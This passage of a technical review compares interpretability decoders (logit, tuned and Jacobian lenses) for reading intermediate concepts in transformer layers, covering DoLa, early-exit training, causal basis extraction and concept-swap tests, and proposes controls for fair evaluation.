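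*The Jacobian lens*, a self-published tutorial, tested more prompts on Qwen3.5-0.8B, scoring each method by how highly the target word ranked at its best layer. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the fixed decoder on all six sets of prompts, including 0.530 against 0.262 on questions with several steps. Its advantage was mostly in the middle of the network. It ranked the intermediate word higher in 59.5% of cases at layer 17, but in only 15.8% in the early layers. This model is little more than twice the size of GPT-2 medium, so small size alone probably doesn't explain the failure on GPT-2.

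Some of the remaining noise in early layers may come from the derivatives. *r lens making j lens more faithful on early layers* introduces a variant of the Jacobian lens meant to stop errors from building up over many layers. It holds some factors, such as the divisor in normalisation, fixed when it passes gradients backwards. For a question about the country where sushi originated, the variant showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the ordinary Jacobian lens did not show it until layer 14.

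The variant did not improve results on the smallest models tested, and improved them most on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In a test of 30 questions, removing the variant's directions usually reduced accuracy more than removing those of the other two lenses. A decoder can therefore fail on an early layer because of its own limitations, even when the layer contains something that could be expressed in words.

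### When a method depends on readable layers

Differences between models also affect methods that use the logit lens to improve answers. DoLa, one such method, assumes that factual knowledge emerges in later layers. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer P and the final layer L. For two possible answers a and b, DoLa compares

$$\log\frac{q_L(a)}{q_L(b)}-\log\frac{q_P(a)}{q_P(b)},$$

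where q is the lens's distribution at each layer. If this is positive, DoLa prefers a.

Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, choosing the best settings for each model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of probability on true answers rose from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia 6.9B. DoLa's developers had tested it on the first Llama family. Among the other eight models, the share barely rose in one, stayed the same in five and fell in two. The largest fall was in Qwen 2 72B, from 0.63 to 0.46. Pythia did worse with DoLa than without it on a second test, which uses news text.

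Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers both stayed low until the same layer, where they began to rise. If the early layer gives both answers the same probability, the second term in the formula is zero and DoLa doesn't change their order. An unreliable early reading can reverse the order. Suppose the final layer makes the right answer 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one, but a biased early reading makes it 4 times as likely. DoLa then divides 1.6 by 4, which gives 0.4, and ranks the wrong answer higher.

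They conclude that factual knowledge doesn't develop gradually across layers, as DoLa assumes it does. But they measured this with the logit lens, so the answers could have built up earlier along directions that the unembedding doesn't read. Repeating the measurement with a tuned lens would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training every layer to use the same decoder

The clearest way to find out whether a transformer's early layers must be unreadable is to train one so that they aren't. Early-exit training does this so that a model can stop at an early layer and save computation. It adds a loss at several layers:

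$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\mathrm{CE}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell),\,\text{next token}\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct token a low probability, and $w_\ell$ sets how much layer ℓ counts toward the loss. In ordinary training, only the final layer counts. CALM, from Google, and LayerSkip, from Meta, both use such losses with one output matrix for all layers. The shared matrix is essential for making earlier layers readable by the final decoder, because if every layer had its own matrix, each could use different directions and still have a low loss.

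LayerSkip also skips whole layers at random during training, and skips later layers more often. Skipping a layer sets its update to zero, which is what the logit lens does to all the layers after the one it reads. The unembedding therefore learns to decode states that lack some of their later updates. Ordinary dropout, which only removes individual values, is a much weaker version of this.

When early layers are trained with their own prediction losses, each must make a usable prediction while also preparing information for later layers. These two goals can conflict, and putting too much weight on the early losses can make the final prediction worse. The extra losses also require more computation.

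Early-exit training shows that a transformer can keep its early predictions in a form that the unembedding can read. The looped transformers that Liang and colleagues trained support the same conclusion, because their output matrix decoded the current answer after every pass. But representations may still drift across layers even when early predictions are readable. The added loss affects only what the unembedding reads, so the direction that represents a feature such as "France" could still change if that feature had little effect on the early prediction.

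Early-exit training can also lower the loss at an early layer by making the model form its prediction sooner, rather than by changing how the layer represents a prediction it already had. Fitting tuned lenses to an ordinary model and to one with early-exit training could separate these effects. If the logit lens did better on the second model but the tuned lens did equally well on both, the extra training would have mainly aligned the early layers' directions with those the final decoder uses. If the tuned lens improved too, the early layers would also contain more information about the next token.

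Making the individual parts of a model easier to interpret doesn't have the same effect. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin built small transformers from units that combine two values between 0 and 1. One type of unit computes "A and B" as A × B, and another computes "A and not B" as A(1 − B). A training penalty of v(1 − v) pushes each value v towards 0 or 1, so that it works like a yes-or-no detector.

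On its own, this penalty backfired. Its average equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v, where μ is the mean of v. That is zero for a detector that is on for half of all texts, but also for one that is always on and so carries no information. Only 2% of the values in the MLP layers became useful detectors. Oskin then added a penalty for values that hardly vary, which raised the share to 25% and reduced perplexity on a word-prediction test from 240 to 144. Letting each unit learn how far to behave like an ordinary one raised the share to 78%. Oskin reports that the models predict text about as well as conventional ones, but they have only 125 million parameters, and each setting was trained only once.

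The middle layers were still unreadable with the fixed decoder. The unembedding's accuracy there was about 5% to 8%, while a fitted linear map reached 30% to 36%. The training objective controls what each unit responds to but not the direction in which it writes its result, so those directions need not align with the unembedding. Oskin had also tried to tie the output of attention heads directly to the vocabulary, but the heads then learned general word frequencies and did not use the context.

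## Whether a fitted decoder reports what a layer holds or what later layers will compute

A fitted map that beats the unembedding may be translating the layer's content more accurately, or it may be computing some of what the later layers would compute. Either would bring its output closer to the model's final output, so distinguishing them requires a test other than agreement with the final output.

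### What the training target rewards

To answer a prompt that asks for the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, a model has to work out "Mars" on the way to "red", and at some layer the state may contain Mars but not yet red. Suppose a decoder shows this by giving "Mars" a probability of 50% and halving the model's final probability for every other token. If the model's final probability for "Mars" is close to zero, this reading has a KL divergence of about 1 bit from the final output, while a reading that copies the final probabilities has a divergence of 0. Training therefore penalizes the tuned lens for showing an intermediate concept, however clearly the state contains it, and rewards it for showing the answer if a matrix can get the answer from the state.

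A decoder with unlimited capacity and access to the states at all positions could minimize its loss by running the remaining layers itself. Its reading would then be the same at every depth, so it wouldn't show how the answer develops. A translator has only one matrix and one offset, but one matrix can do more than change coordinates. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues mention work by Hernandez and colleagues in which a linear map for the relation "plays instrument" produced "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". A translator applies the same matrix to every text, so it can't choose the right relation for each prompt. It can still learn associations that usually hold, as in the earlier example where a regression read Paris from a state that contained only France.

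### Removing directions from the lens and from the model

Because a trained decoder can rely on patterns the model doesn't use, Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens by intervening on hidden states. They checked whether directions that influence the lens's output also influence the model's, and whether changing them affects both outputs in the same way.

To find the directions that matter to the lens, they developed a method called causal basis extraction. It erases a direction v from a hidden state by setting the state's component along v to its average over the dataset. The influence of v on a function f, such as the tuned lens, is the average change in output that this causes:

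$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big],$$

where r(h, v) is the state after the erasure. The method searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues ran this search on a batch of 131,072 tokens. They then erased each direction from the model's own states, let the remaining layers run, and measured how much the final output changed.

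At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction influenced the lens strongly but the model weakly. This is good evidence that the lens, at least at this depth, doesn't depend on features that the model doesn't use.

The model also responded to directions that barely affected the lens. Even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. This may be partly because the test erases a direction at every position at once. The model can use a state to make predictions at later positions, while the lens decodes each position separately, so the lens would miss information that the state holds for later use.

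A lens can pass this test and still mislabel a direction. In an earlier example, a translator decoded Paris and Tokyo from states that contained only France and Japan. Erasing the direction that separates the countries removes the distinction between the capitals from both the translator's output and the model's, so the translator passes the test even though it decoded a city from a state that contained a country.

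Belrose and colleagues measured stimulus-response alignment to test whether the lens and the model change in the same way. They replaced a state's components along the ten most influential directions at a layer with those from another text, chosen at random. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response is the change in the model's. The alignment is a form of cosine similarity between these changes. It is 1 if the two outputs change in the same proportions and negative if they change in opposite directions.

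In Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. But a decoder can score well on this measure by predicting the answer. If the replacement turns France into Japan, the translator's reading and the model's output both move from Paris to Tokyo, and the alignment is 1. A decoder that correctly read France before the change and Japan after it would change the scores of different words than the model does, so its alignment would be 0 if all four words were weighted equally. The actual measure weights words by their probability in the model's original output, so the country names would hardly count.

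Both tests suit Belrose and colleagues' aim of recovering the model's developing prediction. If a state will reliably lead the model to say "Paris", "Paris" is a reasonable reading of that prediction, but the wrong one for someone who wants to know which steps the model has completed so far.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, provide independent evidence that the directions of both the logit lens and the tuned lens affect the model. They raised the score of a word such as "yoga" or "coffee" in a lens's reading, converted the edited reading back into a hidden state, and checked whether the word appeared in the model's text. They used ten topics, 210 open-ended prompts and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b. The two lenses generally succeeded more often than sparse autoencoders, probes or steering vectors. When the text was kept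 close to its normal quality, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Given this result, Barez and colleagues' claim that the two lenses are of little use for interventions seems too strong.

The two lenses also changed the states in very similar directions, so most of the success doesn't depend on the tuned lens's correction. The test covered only words the model then wrote. The direction that makes a model write about yoga may differ from the one it uses when yoga is an unstated step towards another answer.

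### Answers in place of intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues tested unspoken steps, first by comparing the top word from the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses at each layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six prompts. On the prompt that required Mars and then red, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, without first giving "Mars". On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens showed a series of intermediate concepts, while the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. When the prompt was a poem or a face drawn in text characters, the tuned lens gave whitespace because that came next.

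The tuned lens sometimes still showed the intermediate concept. "Mars", "nine" in an arithmetic problem and "big" in a translation problem all appeared in its readings at some layers, but ranked below words related to the output. Gurnee and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

The researchers systematically compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The sets covered multi-step questions, word association, translation, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyme in poetry, and misspelled words. Each concept was a single token, and the researchers chose in advance which position to check for it. A lens recovered a concept at k if it ranked the concept among its top k words at any layer. The researchers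 calculated the share of concepts recovered at various values of k and combined these shares into one score, which is 1 if the lens ranks every concept first at some layer.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and association but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing for association and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a decoder that predicts the next token would be expected to show little else.

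Ranking the lenses by agreement with the model's next-token distribution reversed the order. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens in most layers.

In the first third of the layers, where almost all of the tuned lens's gain came from its offset, the lens wasn't computing answers. Its directions for words there had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and its matrix was close to the identity. However, the matrix starts out as the identity, so it may also be close to it because training barely changed it. From layer 62 to 92, the tuned lens's readings differed from those of the other two lenses until the last few layers.

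A state might already contain "red" at layer 38, and then the tuned lens would be right to show it. To find out which directions the model uses, Gurnee and colleagues deleted each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the output. On multi-step questions, deleting the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much as deleting either of the other lenses' directions. Some of this advantage is built in, because the Jacobian lens derives its directions from effects on final states.

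They also swapped concepts, which is a harder test because the output has to change to one particular answer. If V is a table with the directions for two concepts as its columns, and c holds the two strengths that best describe the state along those directions, the swap gives

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V(c_{\text{swapped}}-c).$$

For example, if Mars is (1, 0, 0), Venus is (0, 1, 0) and the state is (2, 0, 5), the new state is (0, 2, 5). The swap succeeds if the model's top answer changes to the one that matches the new concept. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other two lenses' directions in all three model sizes tested. This is stronger evidence that the Jacobian lens finds steps the model uses, but it doesn't show that "red" was absent when the tuned lens displayed it.

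Gurnee and colleagues found the same tendency to skip ahead in their template lens, a decoder for words of several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the model's states just before the word was due to appear in short passages, subtracted the overall average, and corrected for how the states normally vary. Like the tuned lens, the template lens learns what usually comes before a word, and when applied to early layers it sometimes showed the answer too soon.

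Yet on 50 multi-step questions with single-token intermediates, the template lens recovered the intermediate slightly more often than the Jacobian lens, though it did somewhat worse on swaps. So a decoder based on correlations can also find unspoken steps. The scoring may partly explain how it can find these steps and still skip ahead to the answer. A score that accepts the intermediate at any layer counts a success even if the lens shows the answer, "red", at layer 40 and the intermediate, "Mars", at layer 60.

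### The present token or later ones

The Jacobian lens differs from the logit lens in two ways: it translates each state into the final layer's format, and it counts effects on later tokens. Because normalisation removes the overall scale of the translated state, we can write its matrix as a sum of two parts:

$$J_\ell\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]+\mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t'>t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

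The own-position term contains the identity matrix, as before, and corrects for features that change direction between layer ℓ and the end. The term for later positions has no identity matrix, because information reaches other positions only through attention. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs in which the first position is the same as or earlier than the second, and only 128 of them (1.6%) pair a position with itself. But those 128 pairs may have much larger effects than most of the others.

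Gurnee and colleagues built versions of the lens that used only the token's own position or only later positions. They also tried holding attention patterns fixed and changing the layer at which the derivative ends. They describe the results on Sonnet 4.5 as fairly consistent across these choices. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, concluded that single-token versions beat the logit lens only mildly and that the rest of the full lens's advantage comes from counting later tokens.

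Both descriptions can be true. Suppose, using invented figures, that the logit lens scored 0.50, the own-position version 0.53, the full lens 0.60 and a tuned lens 0.20. The two Jacobian versions would look fairly similar, especially compared with the tuned lens, but 0.07 of the full lens's 0.10 gain over the logit lens would come from later tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues present the Jacobian lens as a correction for changes in representation between layers. If that correction were the main benefit, the own-position version should provide most of the gain. Nanda suggests another reason the logit lens misses concepts. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves basketball at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is an unlikely next word. The logit lens could therefore miss it even if feature directions stayed the same across layers.

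Ostrow and colleagues describe mathematically what averaging over later positions does. If the effect of a feature changes by a factor of $e^{\gamma}$ from one token to the next, averaging over the next H tokens multiplies its strength in the lens by

$$f_H(\gamma)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H}e^{\tau\gamma}.$$

With H = 64, a constant effect gets a weight of 1, one that halves with every token gets about 0.016, and one that reverses sign with every token gets 0. The average therefore favours concepts that remain relevant for a while over details that matter only for the next word. This affects which content the lens shows, which is separate from correcting coordinates. It also helps explain how the Jacobian lens can be the best at finding intermediate concepts and the worst at predicting the next token.

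According to Nanda, Gurnee and colleagues replied that the own-position version looks better than the logit lens in earlier layers, such as the late middle of the model, but that their scores don't capture this. Intermediate concepts are probably still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well. Suppose "Mars" is present from layer 40 to layer 80, and the own-position version shows it from layer 45 but the logit lens only from layer 65. It appears in both lenses at some layer, so both get the same credit. Correcting the coordinates could therefore be very useful for about 20 layers without affecting the score.

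This reply is plausible, and the scoring rule does have that weakness, but the evidence for the reply is the researchers' impression of the readings. The own-position version may also understate what correcting coordinates can do. Gurnee and colleagues cut off attention between positions when they computed it, so it presumably ignores cases where a state affects its own final value by determining what attention retrieves from earlier tokens. The term for later positions also involves translation, since it converts early directions into final ones.

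Two examples from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* suggest that both effects occur. The study asked models to think of a sport without naming it. At layer 42 of one model, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave fragments of punctuation at about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, a looped model, the logit lens found the right word everywhere, but weakly, and the Jacobian lens made it stand out. The directions in Huginn must already have been close to those of the unembedding, so the Jacobian lens seems to have added something besides a change of coordinates. Each example is a single reading that the study selected as typical. Both use the full lens, so they can't show how much later tokens contribute.

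### What a fair test needs

The test prompts should separate intermediate steps from final answers. Questions about the colour of the fourth planet and the colour of the fruit in ketchup both lead to "red", one through Mars and the other through tomato. A question about how many moons the fourth planet has also goes through Mars, but leads to "two". A decoder that predicts the final answer gives similar readings for the two colour questions, while one that reports the current step gives similar readings for the two Mars questions. The model must also be able to answer without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, an intermediate step may be missing from the readings only because the model never computed it.

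Interventions at each layer can show whether the decoder reported an answer before the model had computed it. If the tuned lens shows "red" at layer 40, researchers can swap "red" for "blue" there, and separately swap Mars for another planet. If the model has already computed the answer, the colour swap should change the output and the planet swap should have little effect. If it has only identified Mars, the planet swap should work better. According to Nanda, Anthropic found that swapping the intermediate step in the middle layers was significantly more effective than swapping the answer on multi-step questions. On some prompts in his own team's replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps worked about equally well.

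The directions for these swaps shouldn't all come from one of the lenses under comparison. One alternative is differences between average states, which *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses. Nanda notes that Anthropic tried such directions on arithmetic problems and found the steps in the same ranges of layers as with the Jacobian lens, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the lens. Barez and colleagues also recommend random directions as a baseline, because any large enough change to a state can disturb the output. They warn that the model may still use the information even if deleting a direction has no effect, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

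The scores need controls too. For probes, Barez and colleagues describe selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the same task with random labels. For lenses, one could score each reading against the intermediate concept from a different prompt and subtract the result from the original score. This would remove the credit a lens gets for showing a word like "colour" on every prompt. Another control is a decoder that ignores the state and always returns the same list of common words. This control matters because a filler-only lens seemed to win in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*. A tuned lens with its offset but no matrix would show how much of its score depends on the input.

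Each lens also needs a separate score at every layer, giving the ranks of both the answer and the intermediate. Adding the own-position version of the Jacobian lens to this comparison would settle much of the disagreement over Nanda's reading. If that version clearly beat the logit lens between layers 38 and 58, correcting coordinates would account for a real part of the improvement there. If the two were about equal at those layers and only the full lens did better, the main benefit would come from counting later tokens.

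Researchers could also fit the tuned lens's translators on text that never mentions Mars or its colour, then test them on the question about the fourth planet. A general change of coordinates should still work for a concept missing from that text, but a translator could not learn from it to associate Mars with red. If "red" disappeared from the early readings while the model's own answer stayed the same, the original translator had probably learned the association from the text it was fitted on.
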